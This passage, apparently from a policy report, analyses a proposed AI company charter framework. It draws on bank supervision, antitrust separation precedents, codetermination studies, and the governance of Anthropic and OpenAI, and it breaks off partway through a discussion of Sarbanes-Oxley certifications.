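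Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's investigation of its own oversight of Silicon Valley Bank. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Each finding was a formal notice that something needed fixing. When the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates could cost it too much, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of the bank's investments.

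Barr mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors. But he also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve had then adopted a less assertive style of supervision. Staff told investigators they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. The bank had also grown past a size threshold that moved it to a different team of supervisors and, after long transition periods, to stricter rules. An AI company that outgrew the Charter Authority's $1 billion limit could face a similar gap in oversight.

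Inspectors with access to a company's records and the power to close it may still wait too long, as one bank failure shows. That failure does not prove that bank supervision doesn't work, since nobody hears about the failures it prevents. Jayapal's mandatory penalties directly address the delay, because officials could not keep sending letters for a year.

That answer is least convincing for the largest companies. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected all its deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, because officials feared that customers would rush to withdraw their money from other banks. The government at least had an established procedure for closing a bank and transferring its accounts. It has none for closing an AI developer whose models are used in hospitals, banks and government offices. Officials who would readily close a start-up with 50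 customers might hesitate for months to close a company with 500 million users. If companies came to expect this, the threat of losing a charter would restrain small companies more than large ones.

### Trust charters for crypto companies

A dispute over cryptocurrency companies shows how much a chartering system depends on the person in charge. The OCC supervises about 60 national trust banks, which manage or safeguard other people's assets but do not take deposits or make ordinary loans. On 12 December 2025 it conditionally approved five applicants that planned to hold digital assets for customers. Four of them also planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Orrick's *OCC conditionally approves five bank charter applications focused on digital assets* (2025) reports that the agency said it had judged each application on its merits and by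 its usual process.

The OCC received one application for a new national bank charter in 2024 and approved none. In 2025 it received 18 and approved seven, and by 5 August 2026 it had received another 22 and approved 14. Congress passed a stablecoin law in July 2025 that gave crypto companies a new reason to want a federal charter. But Gould, a Trump appointee, also took over the OCC that month and invited applications. He called the increase a "return to the norm" after years of regulators discouraging applicants, according to Banking Dive (2025). David Sewell, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, told Banking Dive that the change was the most consequential of his career.

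Few of the new approvals produced ordinary banks. American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* cites Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation figures showing that only four new banks opened in 2025, two fewer than in 2024. A friendlier regulator can quickly change who receives a charter, but it can do little about the cost of competing with large banks. S&P Global (2026) reported that only four community banks had opened by mid-2026, though that was more than in all of 2025.

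Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected in May 2026 that at least nine of the new trust companies were "crypto banks" trying to avoid the rules for full banks. She asked Gould for the applications, the OCC's legal reasoning and any communications with the White House or the Trump family about the charters (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses OCC on Approval of Special Charters for Crypto Companies* (2026)).

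Three months later, the OCC gave conditional approval for a trust charter to World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that members of the Trump family had helped found (Lucy, 2026, *Trump-linked crypto firm gets OCC nod for trust bank charter*). Less than two weeks earlier, it had turned down the Dutch online bank bunq. The two applications were for different kinds of business, so the contrast alone does not prove favouritism. But a comptroller appointed by the president had ruled on a company linked to the president's family, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this affected the decision. An AI regulator would face the same suspicion whenever a developer's owners were large donors to the president or prominent critics.

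Companies that already have charters have also joined in. On 2 October 2026 the Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, sued the OCC, arguing that it has no legal authority to give trust charters to crypto companies (Williams (2026), in *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The banks may be right about the law, and they would also benefit from less competition. According to Sanneh (2026), in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*, the case puts 21 trust charters at risk. It also has a better chance than it would have had before 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

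The OCC interprets a statute that has existed in some form for more than 160 years, while the Charter Authority would start with a new one. If Congress left "AI company" and "high-risk" undefined, chartered companies could sue to remove rivals by arguing that the Authority had misread those terms.

### Capture and the regulator's income

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that established companies often want regulation, especially when it lets them control who else may enter their industry. American airlines became the standard example. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start a major scheduled airline and approved none. Fares fell after Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978.

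Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, funded itself with such fees, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12 to 15 percent of them. A Senate investigation found that the agency had identified serious problems with the bank's mortgage lending for years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. The Charter Authority would also fund itself with fees, and if it charged companies by size, a handful of developers might provide most of its budget.

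Unlike the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Authority would not compete with other regulators for companies to charter. Banks can switch between state and federal charters, so a strict regulator may lose both the bank and its fees. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. It found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. An AI company could not leave the Authority for a more lenient regulator, but if the industry captured the Authority, no other chartering agency could make up for its failure.

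### Which large companies would gain

Jayapal believes that charters would open the market. She writes in The Capitol Forum that admitting only companies that meet the conditions would break Big Tech's hold and "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". Her ownership rules would require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up major businesses to get a charter, whereas ordinary licensing tends to protect companies already in the market. A start-up that now rents servers from a company that sells a rival model could instead rent them from one that doesn't.

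This is a good answer to the charge that the framework was written for Big Tech's benefit, but not to the same charge about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies have no search engine or social network to sell, they can afford safety staff and lawyers, and separation would weaken their strongest rivals. They might have to give up their data center projects, but they could gain a lot from a rule that hindered both Google and every new developer.

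Supporters also point to the separate route for smaller companies, but as Broadband Breakfast describes it, this route changes who approves a company and leaves its obligations the same. A start-up would still need a chief safety officer, three reserved board seats and quarterly certifications. If these cost $3 million a year, they would take 30 percent of revenue at a company with $10 million in sales and 0.03 percent at one with $10 billion. The banking data show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with small banks spending more on overheads per dollar of assets than large ones.

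A bill could make the route lighter by exempting companies that only build products on other developers' models, giving new companies a provisional charter that takes effect automatically unless the Authority objects within 60 days, or letting several small companies share a safety officer. Choosing who qualifies is difficult. Company value is a poor guide, because falling costs may eventually let a small team train a dangerous model. A five-person laboratory with a model that can design viruses needs close inspection and a $2 billion company that sells scheduling software needs hardly any, but the framework's threshold would send the laboratory to the Charter Authority and the software company to Congress.

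## Should AI companies be separated from cloud and internet platforms?

Jayapal would separate AI systems from the infrastructure they run on, and AI companies from search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The infrastructure rule would keep suppliers from competing with their own customers, and the separation from search and social media would keep large platforms from pushing their own chatbots on users.

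Neither reason explains the ban on retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. A drug company does not supply AI developers, and owning one would bring a chatbot few new users. A better reason might be that shops and banks give their AI supplier detailed information about their customers and plans, which is risky if the supplier competes with them. But shops and banks can usually choose another supplier or restrict the use of their data by contract, so this ban is the least justified of the ownership rules.

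### What Amazon would have to give up

Amazon Web Services (AWS) would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems, as Saxena reported. Amazon would keep the cloud business and sell or close its Nova models, a small business it launched only in December 2024. AWS had sales of about $129 billion in 2025 and earned more than half of Amazon's operating profit. If Amazon kept Nova, it would be an AI company under the framework and would have to leave retail as well as the cloud business. For a company like Amazon, the infrastructure rule would therefore work as a ban on making models.

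Bedrock, which lets AWS customers use models from Anthropic and other developers on Amazon's servers, is harder to classify. Amazon does not own those models, so a rule based on ownership should let Bedrock continue. But if the rule covered any company that offers models to customers, AWS would have to close Bedrock, which helps small developers reach large corporate buyers. Amazon also trains models for its own use, such as directing warehouse robots, and a bill would have to specify whether those count as AI systems.

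Amazon's investments matter more than either. By the end of 2024 it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. If the ban on cross-equity stakes covered only mutual holdings, Amazon could give up Nova and keep its financial interest in both companies. It would still have a reason to favour them over its other cloud customers.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares, and regulators can find control at a lower level if the company has a controlling influence in other ways. A similar test for AI developers would let a cloud company make small investments in them but not direct them. The cloud company would still have an incentive to favour those developers, since even a shareholder with 15 percent gains when a developer does well.

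### Google, Microsoft and laboratories with their own data centers

Alphabet would conflict with every part of the rules except those on banking and, arguably, retail. It owns Google's search engine, YouTube, a cloud business, its own AI chips, the Gemini models and a biotechnology company, Calico. It would presumably keep search, which brings in more than half its revenue, and spin off Gemini. The search company could still buy AI answers from Gemini under an ordinary contract, as long as it was not an exclusive bundle. Users might notice little difference, though the search company could switch to a better or cheaper model.

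Alphabet also owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. The 25 percent test would probably have allowed that stake. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its October 2025 reorganisation and might have had to sell some of that stake. Both developers have since raised more money, which changes the percentages. Microsoft would also have to choose between its Azure cloud and its own models. It also owns the Bing search engine and the social network LinkedIn.

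SpaceXAI would break both rules, though it isn't a large cloud company. It trains its Grok models in data centers it built in Memphis, and it owns the social network X. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have their own data centers, and OpenAI has been designing a chip with Broadcom. Under a strict reading of the infrastructure rule, all three would have to rent all their infrastructure from outside suppliers. That would make them more dependent on cloud companies, the opposite of what Jayapal wants. A rule limited to companies that rent out computing power would suit her aims better.

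Separation would require Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to stop publishing its Nemotron open-weight models. Nvidia can afford to give models away because they increase demand for the chips needed to run them. Separation would remove that incentive, and small companies would lose a supplier of free models.

### Why a cloud company might favour its own models

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan argued that a platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with businesses that depend on it. Her article was about online marketplaces and similar platforms, but a cloud company that rents servers to AI developers is in the same position.

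Suppose a cloud company earns $10 million a year by renting chips to a start-up, and the start-up's chatbot takes $15 million a year in profit from the cloud company's own chatbot. If the start-up couldn't rent chips elsewhere, the cloud company would be $5 million better off refusing to rent to it. A cloud company without a chatbot would just lose the $10 million by refusing. An outright refusal is easy to notice, but the cloud company could get much of the same benefit by giving the start-up its new chips a few months late.

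Amazon's online shop provides some evidence that platforms act on such incentives. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu followed more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Within ten months Amazon had begun selling 3 percent of them itself, and it tended to pick popular, well-rated ones. The affected sellers became less likely to expand on the site. But shipping became cheaper and demand for the products rose, so customers gained at least in the short term.

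For AI, the best official evidence concerns investments and contracts. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In a summary of the report, the FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that all three cloud companies also develop AI models. According to the FTC's announcement, the cloud companies received shares and rights to revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

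FTC staff warned that these arrangements could affect other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's technology. The report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or measure whether other developers had lost access to chips.

Competition among cloud companies limits the danger that they will give rival AI developers worse service. Anthropic has arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. A large developer that gets bad service from one supplier can move work to another, although rewriting software for different chips takes time. Small developers have less bargaining power. The case for separation is strongest when chips are scarce, because every supplier may then put its own models and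 its biggest customers first.

### What a combined company can do better

When a supplier and its customer each have market power, both add a profit margin. If a cloud service costs $100 to provide and the cloud company and the developer each add 20 percent, users pay $144. A combined company that added 20 percent once would charge $120. Separate companies can reduce the difference with volume discounts, but negotiations are slow and sometimes fail.

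The gasoline industry provides a direct test of separation. During the oil shortage of 1973, refiners supplied their own filling stations ahead of independent ones, as critics fear cloud companies will do with chips. Maryland responded by banning refiners from operating stations, and several other states passed similar laws. In *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control* (2000), Michael Vita, an economist at the FTC, compared prices across states. He estimated that the laws, while protecting independent station owners, raised the price drivers paid by about 2.6 cents a gallon, or roughly 2 percent at the time.

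A combined company can also design chips and models together. Google's engineers know years in advance what kinds of calculation Gemini will need, and can adapt the next chip to them. But companies can also do this without merging. Engineers at Anthropic, which Amazon only partly owns, have worked with Amazon on its Trainium chips. Such cooperation requires the companies to share their plans, and a developer would probably do so more willingly if the chip maker did not sell a rival model.

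The best reason to let cloud companies own shares in developers was that developers needed the money. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars before the models earn much, and few other investors were both rich enough and willing to take the risk. The Justice Department accepted a version of this argument in its case over Google's search monopoly. It first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the demand in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended consequences. The argument is weaker now that the leading developers can raise money from many investors, and Anthropic has filed for a share offering, but it still applies to a new laboratory that wants to challenge them.

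### Railways that owned coal mines

Railways provide the closest precedent for the infrastructure rule. In the late 19th century the railways that served the anthracite coalfields of Pennsylvania also owned most of the mines. Independent mine owners had to ship their coal on a competitor's trains, at rates the competitor set. In 1906 Congress adopted the commodities clause, which barred railways from carrying goods other than lumber across state lines if they had produced or owned them.

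The Supreme Court soon weakened the clause. In 1909 it ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not mean owning the coal, so a railway could keep its mines by putting them into a separate company. The court later blocked some sham arrangements, but in 1936 it let US Steel keep both its steelworks and a railway that carried the steel, because each belonged to a different subsidiary. Alphabet, which holds Google and its other businesses through subsidiaries, could use the same defence against a carelessly written AI law. The infrastructure rule would have to apply to the whole corporate group to prevent this.

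### Banks, securities and commerce

Saxena compares the infrastructure rule to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities (buying new shares and bonds from a company and selling them to investors). Congress feared that a bank with a bad loan to a company would sell the company's bonds to unsuspecting customers and use the proceeds to recover the loan. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and some of its partners left in 1935 to found Morgan Stanley.

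Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this fear in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) by comparing about 120 pairs of bonds from the 1920s. In each pair, a commercial bank's securities affiliate had underwritten one bond and an independent investment bank had underwritten the other. The paired bonds were similar in credit rating, size, maturity and date of issue. The banks' bonds defaulted less often, though they should have defaulted more often if banks had been unloading bad loans. Investors apparently knew about the conflict of interest and distrusted risky bonds from banks, so the banks sold safer ones.

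The finding counts against separation where customers can see the conflict of interest and go elsewhere. A business choosing a model on Bedrock can test Nova against its rivals, so Amazon would gain little by recommending a bad model. The finding is less relevant to a start-up that receives its chips late, because the start-up may never learn why, and a warning about the conflict would not get it the chips sooner.

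In a later study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1997), Kroszner and Rajan found that investors paid more for bonds underwritten by a bank's separate affiliate than for bonds underwritten by an internal department. Bonds also sold for more when the affiliate's board was more independent. A milder rule for AI could require a cloud company to put its models in a subsidiary with its own directors and confidential records. The parent would still profit from favouring the subsidiary, but outsiders would find the favouritism easier to detect.

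Glass-Steagall's ban on affiliations between banks and securities firms stopped being an effective barrier before Congress repealed it in 1999. The ban applied to firms "engaged principally" in securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve began allowing affiliates that earned up to 5 percent of their revenue from the restricted business, and by 1997 it had raised the limit to 25 percent. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most important firms to fail in the 2008 financial crisis, were investment banks that had never combined with a large commercial bank, which is evidence against blaming the repeal for the crisis, as some people do.

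The separation of banking from commerce has been more durable. The 1956 Bank Holding Company Act made companies that owned several banks give up most of their other businesses. Transamerica kept its insurance business and spun off its banks in 1958. The law exempted companies with only one bank, and in the late 1960s the largest banks reorganised to use that exemption. Congress closed it in 1970.

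The separation of banking from commerce is the nearest model for Jayapal's proposed ban on AI companies having other businesses, but some of the reasons for it apply only to banks. A bank that owned shops could refuse loans to competing shops, and losses at its shops could endanger government-insured deposits. An AI company has no insured deposits. It could still refuse to serve its competitors, but a retailer can change AI suppliers more easily than a business in debt can change banks.

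### The breakup of the Bell System

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the Bell System, which owned most local telephone networks, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research center Bell Labs. Its rivals in long distance and equipment needed access to its local networks. The government sued in 1974, and the two sides eventually settled. Harold Greene, the judge who approved the settlement, thought the alternative was a Bell System "restrained by neither regulation nor true competition". Khan quotes the passage at the start of her article. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies, but it kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

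In *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer estimated that the breakup increased telecommunications patents by American inventors by 19 percent, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. The inventions also became more varied. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of progress, and they do not fully capture Bell Labs' later loss of much of the basic research for which it was famous. Nonetheless, this is good evidence that a breakup can help innovation when one company controls access to a network.

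An earlier settlement, in 1956, left AT&T whole but required it to stay out of unregulated businesses and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Schnitzer and two colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that the free licences led to more inventions in other industries, but not in telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the market for telecommunications equipment, so inventors had little chance of selling a competing product there.

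Cloud companies have much less power than AT&T had, because developers can rent from several clouds, while a household in 1980 usually had only one telephone company. The Bell studies support separation most clearly if a few companies come to control an input that developers cannot get elsewhere, such as the newest chips. The studies provide little evidence about owning a bank or a drug company.

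### Why a judge let Google keep its advertising business

Judges are reluctant to break up a company even after finding that it broke antitrust law, as a recent case illustrates. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. Its publisher server, DFP, is software that websites use to manage their advertising space, and its exchange, AdX, auctions that space to advertisers. Google had unlawfully tied the two together and changed its auction rules to favour its own business.

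The Justice Department and 17 states asked the judge to make Google sell AdX and, eventually, DFP. The department's brief called Google's common control of these tools the "root of the evil". Google warned that the exchange's technology, which it estimated handles 55 million requests a second, had to keep working. Judge Brinkema refused to order the sale on 2 September 2026. *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a year that a judge had spared Google a breakup.

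*A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Brinkema's full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". According to a critical account in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a breakup would be too complex, and that requiring Google to share data and work with rival products would achieve the same end. She agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying. She also faulted the government for not securing a buyer, although potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

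Google must instead connect AdX and DFP with competing tools, share auction data and stop steering advertisers' bids to its own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will check that it complies. The order lasts six years, as Google had proposed, rather than the 15 the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless called the outcome "substantial relief" and emphasised that Google had made new concessions during and after the trial. The department said it was still considering its options.

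Brinkema also worried that AI could disrupt the advertising market before a long breakup was complete. She may be right, but that disruption is less reassuring if Google owns the AI, because a new technology weakens an old monopoly only if someone else controls it. This is a better argument for keeping search companies out of AI than any Jayapal has made.

### How a statute would differ from a court order

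A judge can impose a remedy only for a violation. When Judge Amit Mehta refused in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, he wrote that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome for any illegal restraint (PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*). Congress, however, can forbid Amazon to make AI models without first proving that Amazon has mistreated an AI developer. It can prevent the conflict of interest from arising, as Jayapal's 2021 platforms bill would have done for online marketplaces.

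Congress can also consider goals other than competition. Khan found that lawmakers and regulators had separated industries to make them more resilient, to keep the media diverse and to have rules that officials could easily administer. Ease of administration matters a good deal for AI. An inspector enforcing a ban on ownership mainly has to find out who owns what. To enforce Brinkema's order, however, the monitor must understand auctions that run in a fraction of a second. The Justice Department had warned Brinkema that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect".

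A statute would cover every company at once and last until Congress changed it. It could also remove the need to find a buyer, since Amazon or Alphabet could give its shareholders shares in a separate AI business, as AT&T did with the seven regional companies. Shareholders might still demand compensation if Congress forced a sale on poor terms.

Separating an AI company from its parent would be technically difficult even if a statute required it. Gemini runs on Google's chips in Google's data centers, with software that Google's engineers wrote for both. After a spin-off, it would still depend on Google for supply for years. Congress would also lack the evidence about particular companies that a trial produces. A rule for the whole industry would apply to Nvidia's free models and to a small cloud company that builds a model for hospitals, even if neither company had harmed a competitor.

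Congress could start with an equal-service rule like the one Narechania and Sitaraman propose, and forbid cloud companies from sharing developers' information with their own AI teams. It could reserve separation for companies that break these rules or control an input nobody else can supply. The 1956 Bell settlement gives reason to doubt that conduct rules are enough when a company controls its market, and Google's compliance over the next six years will provide newer evidence. Jayapal would not wait for that evidence, because by then a few companies could control both the computers and the models that most people use.

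## Would new board seats and sworn certifications change company conduct?

Splitting up AI companies would change what they own, but their executives and directors would still decide how to train a model and when to release it. Jayapal hopes to influence those decisions with three reserved board seats, a chief safety officer and quarterly certifications.

A board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest deals and oversees how executives manage risk. It usually meets only a few times a year and decides by majority vote. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the executives who want to release it.

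### Three seats on a board of unknown size

As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the framework leaves open how large a board must be and who would choose the safety specialist, the union representative and the public-interest advocate. Their influence would depend heavily on the board's size. Many start-ups have five directors or fewer, so three reserved seats would take control from the founders and investors. On a board of seven, the three would need one ally to win a vote. On a board of fifteen, they would be a fifth of the directors, and the company could dilute their votes further by adding seats. A bill could prevent that dilution by reserving a share of the seats instead of a fixed number.

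Employees could elect the union representative, but a public-interest advocate has no obvious voters. The Charter Authority could appoint the advocate, much as the president appointed five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States. In 1833 these directors complained to Andrew Jackson that Nicholas Biddle had kept them off the committee that handled the bank's most important business. They also reported how much the bank was spending on printing to defend itself in public. Although the five had little power inside the bank, Jackson used their report to justify removing the government's deposits, which seriously damaged it.

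Directors today cannot freely take concerns outside the company, because they must normally keep board business confidential. In Delaware, a director may inspect company records for purposes related to their role and can have a dissent recorded in the minutes. But the chair usually sets the agenda, and the majority can send a sensitive matter to a committee that excludes the dissenter. A bill could give the three directors the right to put safety on the agenda, sit on any committee that deals with it and report concerns to the Charter Authority.

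The new directors would also owe the same duties as other directors. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must serve the company and its shareholders, whoever nominated them. Douglas Fraser, president of the United Auto Workers, joined Chrysler's board in 1980 and had to step aside when the board discussed bargaining with his union. Even in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make directors weigh other interests. The legal duty to prevent public harm in Jayapal's proposal would help, since directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable.

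The new directors would need protection from dismissal too. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and a shareholder with that much power can usually replace a director who causes trouble.

### Worker directors in Germany, Finland and Norway

Economists have studied one of the three seats in some detail, because many European countries give workers the right to elect some members of a company's board, an arrangement called codetermination.

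The best-known study, *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a change in German law. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. The government then dropped the requirement for newly incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones. The study compared companies incorporated shortly before and after the change, and checked for the same difference among limited liability companies, which the change did not affect. It found that worker directors had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. Investment did not fall and may have risen, although critics of worker directors expect owners to invest less if workers can claim more of the return.

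In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared companies above and below that size, before and after the law. Productivity, investment per worker and the companies' chance of survival rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved little if at all.

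In Norway, employees can demand a board seat once a company has more than 30 workers. Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues found in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020) that companies with worker directors paid more. But these companies were also larger and more unionised, and once the economists accounted for those differences, the seats made little or no difference to pay.

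Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that the effects on workers and companies were zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority, which suggests that one union director would achieve even less than German worker representatives with a third of the seats. Another is that workers in these countries already had informal influence over management, so the effect could be larger in the United States, where workers have less influence.

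Giving workers half the seats may be more costly. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) that German companies with equal representation were worth 31 percent less on the stock market than companies where workers had a third of the seats. Jayapal's proposal would not give workers close to half the seats, except perhaps at very small companies.

These studies mostly measure pay, investment and survival. They do not test whether worker directors stop a company from harming its customers or the public, which is the main reason for the seats in Jayapal's framework. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols came closer in *Board-level Codetermination* (2019), which found that German companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to adopt concrete social and environmental policies, such as targets for cutting emissions. But a company already committed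 to such policies might also treat its worker directors better, so the seats may not be the cause.

Volkswagen is a serious counterexample. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. At the time, workers' representatives held half of the company's 20 supervisory board seats, and the state of Lower Saxony held two more. Directors cannot object to something they do not know about, and workers have their own reasons to protect a successful product.

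### What Anthropic and OpenAI have already tried

The two leading AI developers already have boards designed to resist pressure from investors. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, an outside group called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. A company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

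*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in the company's filing that public shareholders' votes will generally make no difference to any result. The seven founders have a special share that disappears only when fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

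Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and influences the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) was written, before the listing. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He had also seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

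Anthropic's employees already have a small role in choosing the board, through a class of shares that votes on a few matters. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a staff vote (凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026)). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The staff vote could therefore help the founders resist a good choice by the trust, as well as protect employees from a bad one.

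Jayapal's public-interest advocate would partly duplicate Anthropic's trust, but the safety specialist could add independent safety expertise. The four current trustees are a global health leader, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did AI safety research before he co-founded the company, but he cannot give the board an independent opinion of his own decisions.

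The seats would also be hard to fit into this structure. If Anthropic added three directors to its seven, the trust would choose only four of the ten and lose its majority. If the new directors took existing seats, they would displace people chosen by the trust or the founders. A law meant to make AI companies more accountable could weaken one of the few outside checks a company has created for itself.

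The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm. It owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September, attends the commercial board as an observer but cannot vote there, as Stokel-Walker reports. So at OpenAI, the framework would give a safety specialist a vote more than it would add expertise. The foundation could still remove that director unless the bill prevented it.

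Even a majority of board votes may not be enough to change a company's conduct. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Still, the episode points to a risk with the union seat. Employees who own shares in a fast-growing company may side with its chief executive against a cautious board, and a representative elected by OpenAI's staff might have voted to bring Altman back.

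### A safety officer who reports to the board

At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under Jayapal's proposal, a chief safety officer could take a disagreement over that decision to the board.

Large banks have a similar post, the chief risk officer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were. One measure was the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, a rough sign of influence. Banks that scored well before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the study cannot show that a law requiring one would have the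 same effect. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it failed.

Boeing is a less encouraging example. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, it set up a board committee on safety in 2019 and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The next month, experts reviewing Boeing for the Federal Aviation Administration reported that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently. Appointing an officer at headquarters does not ensure that the officer learns what is happening on the factory floor or in an AI laboratory.

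The officer's independence would depend on details that a bill would have to supply. A chief executive who can dismiss the officer or cut the safety budget can easily discourage the officer from reporting problems. The bill could require the board's consent for both actions and let the officer meet the directors without executives present.

### What happened when executives had to sign the accounts

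The nearest precedent for Jayapal's quarterly certifications is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify with each quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its reporting. A separate criminal provision sets a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report and 20 for doing so wilfully, compared with five for perjury.

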